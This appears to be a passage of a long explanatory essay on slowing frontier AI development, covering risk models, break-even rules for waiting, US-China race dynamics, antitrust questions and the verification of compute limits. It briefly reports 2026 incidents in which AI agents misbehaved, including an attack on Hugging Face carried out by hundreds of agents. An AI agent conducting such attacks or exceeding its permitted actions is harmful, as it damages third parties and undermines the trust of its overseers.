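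Extra time can also increase the danger. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a single AI company that faces two kinds of danger. Running a model adds danger every month, while moving to a stronger model adds danger that depends on the size of the step and not on how long it takes. If the company takes the same steps more slowly and does nothing else, it faces the same danger from the steps and more months of danger from running its models. Slowing down therefore reduces the total risk only if researchers learn enough in the extra months.

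Gan's scenario takes its 75 per cent risk at full speed from the AI Futures Project. The company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows its original development schedule from a later start. The growing supply of chips limits the loss from this delay. If compute doubles every six months, a company that starts a year late has four times as much. Capability research that would have taken half its compute then takes only an eighth, and the company can use much of the rest for safety. In the scenario, the risk falls to 8 per cent, no model arrives more than a year late, and customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of AI services.

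This works only if safety research is productive enough, and nobody has measured whether it is. The scenario includes a ceiling on danger close to an example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, under which no company may incur more than 1 per cent of existential risk per month. (A company that stayed at that limit would run about an 11 per cent risk over a year.) To stay under the scenario's ceiling, safety research would have to cut the danger of the final model by a factor of 57, or nearly six halvings. At the productivity Gan assumes, this takes at least 17 months, even with all compute devoted to safety research. If safety research were only half as productive, no rule could keep the danger under the ceiling without delaying models by more than a year.

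Developers could also do more safety research without slowing anything down, by using compute that would otherwise serve customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) estimates that this could cut the risk from 75 to 51 per cent while every model arrives on its original date. Customers would give up 11.5 per cent of their services during the period. Supporters of restraint can answer that 51 per cent is still a terrible risk, but opponents can fairly ask why governments should not start with this measure.

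All of these percentages follow from the AI Futures Project's guesses about how dangerous AI is and how well safety research works. They show which policies fit together under those guesses, but they aren't evidence that the guesses are right.

### Whether anyone would use the time well

Some rules, such as Amodei's waiting periods, would slow ordinary progress only a little. A stricter rule might stop companies from training larger models for a year. Astral Codex Ten describes the standard objection to such a pause, called "compute overhang". Chips would keep improving during the pause, so when it ended, companies would rush to use them and AI would advance in one large jump. Sudden progress seems more dangerous than gradual progress because people get less chance to find faults in weaker systems first.

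In Gan's scenario, the same growth in compute makes the delay safer, because the company resumes development at the speed it would have gone without the pause and uses the surplus compute for safety. So whether an overhang is dangerous depends on what the rules allow after the pause. The overhang objection applies most strongly to a six-month pause with no rules for what follows, which is what the 2023 letter asked for.

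It is harder to judge whether the people with the extra time would use it for safety. Amodei admits that pacing must not become "an empty exercise". thezvi reads Amodei as believing that careful work and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable, and considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". If the standards are inadequate, a year spent meeting them more thoroughly would achieve less than Amodei expects. Some pauses are also too short to show whether companies would use the time for safety. OpenAI paused the training of GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time, for a little more than two weeks, according to The Indian Express.

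Carlsmith, who supports restraint, wants to use the time gained mainly for alignment research, much of it done by AI, because human researchers are scarce and slow. Eliezer Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares would rather use it to make humans more intelligent and let them solve the problem, which Carlsmith expects would take more than a decade. A two-year plan calls for a very different kind of restraint than a twenty-year plan, so a proposal to slow down needs to specify how much time it seeks.

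He also warns against thinking of restraint as one long pause after which the race resumes. He thinks it would be better to check at each new level of capability whether developers have met the standard for continuing, which would at least make the length of any delay depend on results.

Bostrom lists several ways in which a pause could leave people worse off than no pause:

- It comes too early, people conclude that it was pointless, and they refuse another when it would have helped.
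- Companies and officials fill it with paperwork that crowds out real work on risk.
- It exempts national security, so development moves to the military, where fewer people can see it.
- It was meant to be short, but becomes permanent because those in charge always find a reason to wait a little longer.

He calls these dangers "many and quite plausible". They are reasons to design restraint carefully. They count most against long government pauses and least against a leading company using part of its lead to pause, since that pause ends when a competitor catches up.

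### What people lose by waiting

Opponents of a slowdown say it would delay cures and scientific discoveries, and Amodei agrees that these are at stake. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Bostrom's argument centres on such deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, and he says superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths. He therefore compares building it to having risky heart surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill you, rather than to playing Russian roulette.

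His simplest model compares building superintelligence at once with never building it. He assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years left. Building it would then raise life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, that chance would have to be below 33 per cent.

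The 97 per cent figure sounds monstrous, and Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's position abhorrent accelerationism. That charge is partly unfair. Bostrom counts only the interests of people now alive, leaves other moral considerations for later work, and denies that any particular policy follows from his numbers. But the charge has some basis, because in many of his scenarios the best choice is to reach AGI sooner than companies would by default. The more useful question is about timing, since almost nobody has to choose between getting superintelligence today and never getting it.

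#### The break-even rule

Suppose people could launch superintelligence now or wait another year. Let *p* be the chance that a launch now ends in catastrophe, and let *m* be the share of people who will die during that year but whom superintelligence could have saved. Waiting loses those lives only if a launch now would have succeeded, because in a catastrophe the same people would have died anyway. The chance of success is 1 − *p*, so the expected loss from waiting is *m* × (1 − *p*). Waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than that.

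The rule follows from Bostrom's equations, apart from a small correction for the deaths that would still happen after a successful launch. Binder (2021) had already reached much the same condition in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, and was surprised by how easily it could be rational to accept a risk of a few per cent.

Carlsmith supplies two values for *m*. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, which gives 0.75 per cent. For someone who cares mainly about whether humanity survives, the loss from waiting is instead the risk of some other disaster that ends civilisation, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. He puts this at 0.1 per cent a year, or roughly 10 per cent a century. With *p* at 20 per cent, the sums are:

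- 0.75 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.6 percentage points for people now alive
- 0.1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.08 percentage points for the survival of humanity

If a year of safety work would cut the risk from 20 per cent to 19 per cent, it is worth waiting on either measure. Carlsmith thinks a yearly fall of this size would be easy to achieve, "maybe not for decades, but at least for years".

The bar changes a great deal with the size of the risk:

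| Risk now | Yearly fall needed, for people now alive | Yearly fall needed, for humanity's survival | The fall for people now alive, as a share of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.74 points | 0.099 points | 74% |
| 20% | 0.60 points | 0.08 points | 3% |
| 50% | 0.38 points | 0.05 points | 0.75% |
| 90% | 0.08 points | 0.01 points | 0.08% |

When the risk is very high, less progress on safety is needed to justify waiting, because those who die during the wait would probably have died in the launch anyway. If the risk is 90 per cent, almost any progress justifies another year. If it is 1 per cent, researchers would have to remove about three quarters of it in a single year for the wait to be worthwhile for people now alive. Carlsmith criticises some supporters of restraint because they would keep waiting at 1 per cent or less, or until somebody could formally prove that AI was safe, without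 asking how fast the risk was still falling.

#### Why Bostrom and Carlsmith disagree

Bostrom's model usually recommends shorter waits than Carlsmith would like, and much of the difference comes from the yearly risk of death. Bostrom sets it at 2.5 per cent, because a constant risk of that size gives an average of 40 more years of life. With *p* at 20 per cent, the risk of catastrophe would have to fall by about 1.9 points a year to justify waiting, three times as much as with Carlsmith's figure.

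Carlsmith thinks that 2.5 per cent is too high, though he says he hasn't fully worked out why the two estimates differ. They seem to differ because a person's risk of death is very low for decades and then climbs steeply, so a population with 40 years left on average loses far fewer than one in 40 of its members in the next year. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.75 per cent of the world's population. Carlsmith's number is therefore better for a delay of a few years, but it is too low for a delay of several decades, because everyone now alive would be getting older.

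The choice greatly changes the best wait. Suppose the risk starts at 20 per cent and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists a best wait of about eight months in its tables. Putting 0.75 per cent into the same equation in place of 2.5 lengthens that to about eleven years. The best wait for people now alive is somewhere between the two, because they would age during those eleven years, but it is probably still years long.

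#### What the rule leaves out

The rule counts only deaths and, unless one uses the 0.1 per cent figure, only deaths among people now alive. Carlsmith calls it a "glaring omission" to ignore future people when the risk is to the whole future of humanity. Counting them makes much longer delays worthwhile, because their existence doesn't depend on whether superintelligence comes this decade or the next, as long as it goes well.

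Discounting, which means giving less weight to benefits the further off they are, usually favors waiting too. It greatly reduces the value of the centuries of extra life that superintelligence might bring, but barely changes the weight given to the danger of dying soon. In the example where Bostrom recommends waiting eight months, a discount rate of 3 per cent a year extends the wait to 2.6 years. If the risk is 50 per cent and safety work makes no progress, the same rate changes his recommendation from launching immediately to never launching.

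By contrast, if life after superintelligence would be twice as good as life now, people lose more with each year of waiting. Adding that assumption to the discount rate changes the recommendation in the eight-month example to an immediate launch. If people also value each extra year of life less than the one before, the recommended wait is about 1.1 years. Small changes in assumptions that nobody can check can therefore reverse the advice, at least when the risk is moderate.

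An average also hides conflicts between people's interests. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose, while waiting does less harm to people who are young and comfortable. He argues that a society that gives priority to the worst off should therefore want superintelligence sooner. Carlsmith, however, observes that if Bostrom's model described what people want, most of them would be obsessed with surviving until superintelligence arrived. They aren't, and it's not clear that this is a mistake.

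Finally, *m* can change during the delay. Weaker AI systems might reduce deaths and other dangers in the meantime, which would make waiting less harmful. They might also help somebody make a biological weapon, which would make waiting more harmful. Carlsmith's figures also assume that safe superintelligence would end all these deaths and dangers at once. If it prevented only half of them, waiting would do half as much harm, and the bar would be half as high.

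### How economists treat the trade-off

Economists have studied similar choices without assuming that AI would make people live for centuries. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones considers a planner who must decide how long to use AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If people already live well and would gain little from becoming richer, the planner should stop early, because they have more to lose from extinction than to gain from growth. But if AI also reduces mortality, the planner should accept much more risk in total, because AI could then save lives as well as end them, as in Bostrom's model.

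Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman ask how fast a society should adopt a new technology while it is still learning how harmful the technology is. According to Gan's summary of their 2024 paper, they conclude that it should adopt the technology gradually. The reasoning is that waiting lets society make later decisions with better information. Joshua Gans, however, concludes that faster adoption is generally better when people learn about the harms by using the technology.

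The 2026 incidents give some support to each. OpenAI and Anthropic learned what their agents would do by running them, and waiting would not have taught them that. But they could learn from those mistakes only because the damage was small. Learning by use is a good policy only for harms that people can repair, so the disagreement between these models again depends on how likely an irreversible catastrophe is.

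### Reasons that do not depend on catastrophe

Somebody who puts the risk of catastrophe near zero could still want AI to develop more slowly because of its effect on jobs. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei predicted that AI as capable as all humans would arrive within two years and displace half of entry-level knowledge workers within five (Fortune, 2026). Fortune adds that he has been largely accurate about AI's abilities but not always right about its effects. If he is right this time, a student who starts a four-year degree today may graduate into a profession that has stopped hiring beginners. Slower change would give students, employers and governments more time to respond.

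The threat to jobs is a better argument for slowing the use of AI than for slowing its development. Most organisations have hardly begun to use agents, so companies could go on replacing workers with existing models for years after frontier training stopped. A government worried about jobs could act more directly through employment law, retraining or taxes.

Another reason is that political institutions are slow, as Amodei argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He says AI models took only four years to go from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. If a legislature spends four years on a law about such models, the law will be out of date when it passes. He also argues that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that the public needs time to deliberate.

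*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a sceptical reply to this kind of argument. The reply is that people should work on alignment now and leave other problems until later, because aligned superintelligence could help solve them, and if superintelligence is misaligned, they will hardly matter. This is somewhat convincing for problems that only superintelligence would create, but much less so for those that come earlier, such as job losses or a government using AI to entrench its own power. By the time aligned superintelligence existed, the people controlling it might not want to fix these earlier problems.

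However, these reasons make it hard to say when a slowdown should end. Researchers can at least try to estimate whether the risk of catastrophe is still falling. Carlsmith points out that it is much harder to say when a society is "ready", and that some problems, such as the concentration of power in a few hands, can get worse during a pause. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 so that the world is ready for it. Suppose that superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030 with a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe. On Carlsmith's figure for deaths, waiting ten years would benefit people now alive only if the risk fell below about 14 per cent by 2040. For the survival of humanity, a fall to just over 19 per cent would be enough.

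## Whether restraint can hold between rival companies and countries

Several companies and at least two governments decide separately whether to launch superintelligence, although Carlsmith's and Bostrom's calculations treat the launch as one decision. Each company or government may fear that if it waits, a rival won't. Many opponents of restraint consider this a decisive objection, because they think anyone who slows down will lose.

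Their argument assumes a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, even though both would do better if both cooperated than if neither did. Carlsmith thinks the AI race could instead resemble a "stag hunt", in which two hunters can bring down a stag together, but a hunter who expects the other to leave does better hunting a hare alone. Each player in a stag hunt does best by cooperating if the other cooperates, so the players mainly need confidence in each other.

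### The race as a game

Carlsmith imagines that your country and a rival could each build superintelligence. The chance of human extinction is 50 per cent if your country builds it first, 60 per cent if the rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes.

Which game this is depends on how much worse you think a world led by your rival would be, and Carlsmith gives no number for that. The values that follow are assumptions, added to find the dividing line. Suppose a world order led by you is worth 1, one led by your rival is worth *v*, extinction is worth 0, and a shared order is worth the average, (1 + *v*)/2. Suppose also that if you both rush, each of you has an even chance of finishing first, and that your rival sees everything in mirror image. Your expected values are then:

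| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0.9 × (1 + *v*)/2 = 0.45(1 + *v*) | 0.4*v* |
| You rush | 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.2*v* |

If your rival rushes, rushing is better for you too, because 0.25 + 0.2*v* is more than 0.4*v* as long as you don't prefer the rival's order to your own. If your rival holds back, holding back is better for you when 0.45(1 + *v*) is more than 0.5, or when *v* is above about 0.11. The race is then a stag hunt, in which mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable. When *v* is below about 0.11, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which rushing is always better for you even though you would both be better off if you both held back.

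On these numbers, the pessimistic version of the race applies only to players who think a rival's world order would be worth less than about a ninth of their own. Some people do think this, especially if they expect the rival to impose a permanent dictatorship. But the threshold also depends on how much safer a slower pace would be. If mutual restraint lowered the risk only to 30 per cent, *v* would have to be above 0.43. If it didn't lower the risk below 50 per cent, no value of *v* up to 1 would make holding back the better choice. The race argument therefore depends partly on whether safety research would use the time well.

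Even in a stag hunt, holding back makes sense only if you are confident enough that your rival will too. At a *v* of 0.5, you need to think the chance is above about 46 per cent. At a *v* of 0.2, it has to be above 84 per cent. Inspections would raise that confidence. Loud predictions that the other side will cheat lower it, and Carlsmith warns that they can be self-fulfilling.

#### When one side doubts the danger

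Now suppose one player thinks the chance of extinction is zero. It values rushing alone at 1, which is more than the (1 + *v*)/2 it would get from mutual restraint. If both rush and each is equally likely to win, it also expects (1 + *v*)/2, so it gains nothing from even a perfectly enforced agreement.

Being ahead gives a player reason to refuse an agreement only if it also thinks the danger is small. Suppose *v* is 0.5 and a player gives itself an 80 per cent chance of winning. Racing is worth 0.9 to it and mutual restraint only 0.75. If it also accepted Carlsmith's risk figures, it would value racing at 0.44 and restraint at 0.675.

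Carlsmith argues that a player who doesn't believe in the risk makes the situation worse than a prisoner's dilemma, because that player wouldn't want a deal on restraint. Better evidence about the risk might help, but better inspections can't.

### What governments did in autumn 2026

President Trump's public position in September was close to that of the doubting leader. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that he called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX". Later that month, after meeting Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Washington, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News's *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He also said that the American lead was a year or more and that a country in the lead doesn't open up its work to others.

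China objected as well. In his September essay, Amodei had wanted to keep American limits on chip exports and had called a Chinese lead in AI a grave danger. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reports that Beijing described the calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". The state newspaper China Daily, quoted by Tom's Hardware, complained that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global".

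The game shows why this complaint is partly justified. An agreement that keeps China behind wouldn't lead to an evenly shared order. Suppose a joint slowdown led to an order that was four-fifths American and one-fifth Chinese. On the same assumptions, China would prefer restraint to rushing alone only if its *v* were above 0.44, instead of 0.11. The United States would do better to hold back in return at any *v* from 0 to 1. Export limits may slow China if it breaks an agreement, but they also make it less willing to sign one.

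The two governments did agree on some smaller measures. In September they promised a channel for telling each other about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi said that AI must always remain under human control. Trump said before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed. By 11 November the channel was still a plan. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue in Shenzhen would create it and that the two sides would share methods of testing models.

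Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this. Trump also said that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if these would destroy "trillions of dollars of value", as Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent*. That is a softer line than in September, but three days before the meeting his Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, and Bessent insisted that the United States must stay ahead.

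None of this limits how capable either country's models may become. A hotline is worth having even if the two countries intend to race, since neither wants to mistake an accident for an attack. It might also build some of the confidence a larger agreement would need, but it has hardly started.

WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* reports that Susan Rice, national security adviser under President Obama, has proposed going much further by negotiating a freeze with China on training and releasing new models until both governments can ensure that AI won't escape human control. As long as Trump refuses to slow AI development, there is nobody on the American side to negotiate it.

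### Whether companies may agree to slow down

Restraint is easier among companies in the same country, because a government can bind all of them. A company that holds back then knows its rivals must do the same. Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about this kind of regulation, though still fairly pessimistic in absolute terms.

Without a law, the companies would have to agree among themselves to slow down. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors to make agreements that restrain trade. Lawyers at Holland & Knight warn in *AI Pacing Agreements* that a promise to slow down together can look like an agreement to restrict output or innovation, and that existing legal protection for joint research covers only part of such a promise. Because of this risk, Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

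US antitrust officials have been skeptical of calls to exempt AI companies from antitrust law. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption. He later called this "moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks existing law already allows some cooperation on safety and has offered to meet any company with a specific concern. Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, prominent antitrust officials in the previous administration, also see no need for an exemption.

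Antitrust law probably allows rival companies to cooperate on most safety work. In 2014 the government said that companies could normally share technical information about cyberattacks, and warnings about misbehaving AI agents seem similar. But as Mondaq notes, that statement doesn't settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. The Justice Department is reportedly considering new guidance.

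Some senators are more sympathetic and tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to a defence bill (Gold, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026). By early October, AI companies had asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together (Koenig, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, 2026). Meanwhile, Ferguson has opened an investigation into several leading companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices (Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026).

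#### The consumers' lawsuit

On 18 September four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports their claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, reducing the value of the subscriptions. The plaintiffs say the agreement largely took shape on 12 September, when Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly endorsed Amodei's essay.

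*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs built their complaint from executives' public statements. These statements seem to be weak evidence of a pact. The executives agreed that slowing down would be good, but none of them named a speed or a date, and Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting work on safety. The court does not seem to have ruled yet.

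The plaintiffs in the suit accept that a company may slow down by itself and object only to what they call the "shortcut" of collective restraint, as Huamani reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). But companies find it hard to slow down alone. In a July statement that Huamani also describes, senior employees of several leading laboratories admitted to "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". If the plaintiffs won, a company could slow down only by acting alone, when the competitive disadvantage is greatest.

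A statute would avoid most of this difficulty, because companies that all wait 60 days to comply with a law haven't made an agreement with each other. The legislation Amodei proposed in November would therefore be legally safer than a private pact.

#### Whether a freeze protects the leaders

Some smaller developers object that a slowdown would favor the companies already ahead. David Bellamy, a researcher at the Institute of Foundation Models in the United Arab Emirates, told NPR that the institute's model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that in an industry-wide freeze, whoever has the strongest model today would dominate the market. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, thinks a privately coordinated slowdown would lock in the advantage of the few laboratories with the most compute and money.

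The objection that limits protect the leaders is a good one against a freeze that binds everyone. It is much weaker against a rule that binds only frontier companies, such as Amodei's waiting period, because the companies behind them could carry on and narrow the gap. Legislators therefore have to choose between protecting the leaders and letting others catch up. A critic who says the same rule would do both needs to explain how.

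Aidan Gomez, another co-founder of Cohere, objects to a few companies writing the rules under an antitrust waiver, according to The Indian Express. His objection applies whichever companies the rules bind, so legislators have reason to hear from smaller firms before writing any rules.

### How inspectors could check a limit

Amodei writes in his essay that any agreement with China must either have "ironclad verifiability" or be so limited that cheating wouldn't be a military catastrophe. How close inspectors could come to ironclad verifiability depends on what they have to check.

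Chips are the easiest place to start. Carlsmith notes that their supply depends on a few companies, such as the Dutch machine maker ASML and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Governments could count the chips as they leave the factory, require owners to register them, and send inspectors to the data centres. Engineers may be able to add technical checks as well:

- Chips could report where they are, so that smuggled ones would show up.
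- Chips could connect only to approved partners, which would stop an owner from secretly joining thousands of them into one training cluster.
- Meters could record how much computing a customer has used.
- "Attested" training could produce a record that proves how a developer trained a model.

An inspector can know where a chip is without knowing who is using it. The American restrictions of 16 November cover data centres outside China because Chinese entities can rent computing power there. An international agreement would need to cover cloud customers as well as chip owners.

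A government could also throw the inspectors out. Carlsmith thinks an agreement may need to be backed by the threat of cyberattacks or even military strikes on data centres, and mentions the odd idea that countries could deliberately build approved data centres where their rivals could easily hit them. These measures might discourage cheating, but they would also make a dispute over AI more likely to become a war.

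#### Why a stop is easier to check than a safety standard

An agreement that lets development continue when it is safe needs people to examine models as well as count chips. A national regulator can do this, because a company can show its evidence to officials who don't build AI and who keep its secrets from competitors.

Carlsmith sees no obvious equivalent between hostile countries. If the United States had to prove to an international body that its next model was safe, American officials would assume its methods would reach Beijing. Any secret Chinese project could then use them, which would shorten the time restraint could safely last. China would have the same worry about the United States.

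This complicates Rice's freeze, because inspectors could check data centres to confirm that it had begun, but ending it would require somebody to judge both countries' most valuable models. Sharing test methods, as the new dialogue is supposed to do, is a modest way to start on the problem because sharing a test reveals much less than sharing a model.

### Where checking fails

Algorithms keep improving, and an algorithm can fit on a laptop. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. A secret project with a tenth of the leader's compute needs 3.3 halvings to match a leader who has stopped, and one with a hundredth needs 6.6. That gives these times to catch up:

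| Compute of the secret project | Halving every 5 months | Every 8 months | Every 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the leader's | 17 months | 27 months | 47 months |
| 1% of the leader's | 33 months | 53 months | 93 months |

Progress might slow down during a pause, because researchers need a lot of compute for experiments and fewer people would be working on capabilities. It could also speed up if AI systems did more of the research. The table is only a rough guide, but it explains why Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident in a pause of a few years and doubts that one could last for decades. (A few years might be enough, since he also expects the first years of extra safety research to be the most valuable.)

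A fixed cap on training compute gets weaker every year because the compute needed to reach a given capability keeps falling. If that requirement halves every 8 months, the cap has to fall tenfold about every 27 months to keep the same capabilities out of reach. After four and a half years, inspectors would be looking for training runs a hundredth the size of those they started with, in many more places. Distillation, in which a model is trained on the outputs of a stronger one, makes the cap even harder to enforce.

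Governments can hide laboratories too, as the Soviet Union did with its biological weapons programme. An inspector who finds no forbidden data centre can't conclude that nobody is doing forbidden research, and each government knows the other could be hiding some. Carlsmith worries that two sides could keep racing on algorithms after they had stopped racing on chips.

### What a limit could make worse

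Opponents argue that a limit would cause four different harms even if it held for some time.

#### Catch-up by less careful developers

If careful developers slow down, careless ones may reach dangerous capabilities first. The game above already includes a rival who is somewhat less careful than you. If the risk from that rival's superintelligence rose from 60 to 90 per cent, then with a *v* of 0.5 you would need to be 56 per cent sure that it was holding back, up from 46, for restraint to be your better choice. A more careless rival therefore makes trust more important, but holding back is still better than rushing if the rival has stopped.

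Rivals can also easily misjudge which of them is careless. Bessent said that the AI-based attacks people see come from Chinese models, and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay ahead. But hundreds of agents running on OpenAI's models carried out the attack on Hugging Face, according to Holland & Knight.

A leader can also slow down without an agreement by using up part of its lead, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". Trump treats an American lead of a year or more as a reason not to slow down, but such a lead would also make slowing down less risky. If Bellamy's institute is only six months behind, however, a slowdown by American companies alone could last about six months before somebody else caught up.

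The worry that authoritarian governments will gain ground is more serious. Carlsmith thinks advocates of restraint have been too unwilling to admit this drawback. A freeze could in principle hold everyone in place, but he expects that in practice democracies would lose some or all of their lead under many versions, particularly if they had to share secrets to prove that their models were safe.

#### A sudden jump when the pause ends

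An overhang is more dangerous between rivals than inside one careful company, which can choose to resume development slowly. Two countries whose agreement has just collapsed would each be afraid to do that.

The jump after a pause could be large. Suppose that during a two-year pause companies kept increasing their compute 3.3-fold to fivefold a year, and better algorithms kept halving the compute needed for a given level of performance every 8 months. The added chips would give an increase of 11 to 25 times and the algorithms another 8 times, so the first training run after the pause could use roughly 90 to 200 times as much effective compute as the last one before it. Without a pause, the same increase would be spread over two years, and people could learn from several models along the way.

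This is an upper estimate, because companies forbidden to train larger models would buy fewer chips, though how many fewer depends on the rule. According to *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called for an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs, with companies still allowed to sell access to existing models. This would keep more of AI's benefits, but it would also give companies a reason to keep building data centres that they could later use for training.

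Governments could reduce the jump when a pause ends by raising the cap in steps and testing the models at each one. That works if they end the pause deliberately. If it ends because somebody cheated, they lose the chance to raise the cap gradually, so an agreement that is likely to break after two years may be worse than none.

#### Concentration of power

A regulator that approves AI models doesn't have to own any. Carlsmith compares it to the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft but doesn't build them. So strong regulation within a country doesn't have to concentrate control of AI.

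The easiest solutions to the problem of secrecy between countries would give a few people control of the most powerful technology there is. Governments could pool their research in a single international project, which would leave no secrets to leak, or one country could become dominant enough to impose the limit on everyone else. Carlsmith counts this concentration of power among his central concerns about restraint, and is most worried by plans that rely on AI-powered military dominance, even by democracies.

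He suggests splitting oversight among several independent bodies, making their work transparent and having their powers expire unless governments renew them. Racing also concentrates power, since the winner may end up with the same dominance and no rules. The objection about concentrated power is therefore strongest against certain designs, above all a single world project, and weak against inspectors who can only count chips.

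#### Surveillance

On the panel where Hendrycks made his proposal, Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, replied that enforcing such a pause would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". This seems exaggerated for the first few years. Inspectors would have to watch chip factories, large data centres and the companies that rent from them, which would be intrusive for those businesses but wouldn't require reading private messages.

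Hodak would be right about a ban on algorithmic research. A government would have to monitor what researchers write, run and say to each other to be confident that nobody was working on better methods, and Carlsmith finds that prospect "extremely scary" even with AI tools that protect privacy. A limit on training would also have to cover smaller and smaller computers as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, so a pause that needs only factory and data-centre inspections in its second year could need something much closer to Hodak's description by its tenth.

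## Whether technologies can be refused: past cases

Many people think nobody can hold back a useful technology for long, so they would expect a limit on AI to fail even if inspectors could check every data centre. At a US Senate hearing, William Dally, a senior vice president at the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses often spoke this way and that senators picked up the idea. Senator Richard Blumenthal said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." He may have been right, but senators vote on the laws that could impose one.

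The strong form of the belief that AI is inevitable holds that people will eventually build whatever it is possible to build. The weak form holds that they will build whatever is profitable, because if one company or country refuses, another will take the profit.

### Whether people build everything they can

In *The Future of Humanity*, Nick Bostrom (2009) proposed a "technological completion conjecture": as long as science and technology do not effectively stop, people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". He compares research to pouring sand into a large box. Where you pour decides which corners fill first, but the whole box fills if you keep pouring.

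Bostrom also says the conjecture could be false if a physically possible technology is too difficult for anyone ever to develop, or if people never develop something that they could have. He sets no timetable, and he points out that having a capability doesn't mean that anyone will use it. A two-year pause and a ban on selling chatbots as therapists are therefore compatible with the conjecture. Only a permanent worldwide ban on superintelligence would conflict with it.

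Some writers claim that technological progress is inevitable. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces this idea to the American historian Henry Adams, who noticed how fast coal extraction was doubling and extended the pattern to human thought. Adams expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects humans and AI to merge in the mid-2040s and calls that event our "destiny".

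Scholars who study technology and society mostly dislike this kind of history. Tudge and Schmitt (2026) write in *Acting Upon Us* that their field has "conclusively rejected" technological determinism, the idea that technology alone shapes society. This is a fair reply to Kurzweil, but it doesn't refute the weak form, the view that companies will build whatever pays, because that view already explains technology by what people want and how companies compete.

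The historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, quoted in Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026), doubt that technology drives history, but add that "the fact that influential people believe that it does has real consequences". Fisher and Severini describe one such consequence for AI. People who are sure that it will transform society feel pressure to develop it first, and their hurry then makes the change look unstoppable.

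### Whether people build everything that pays

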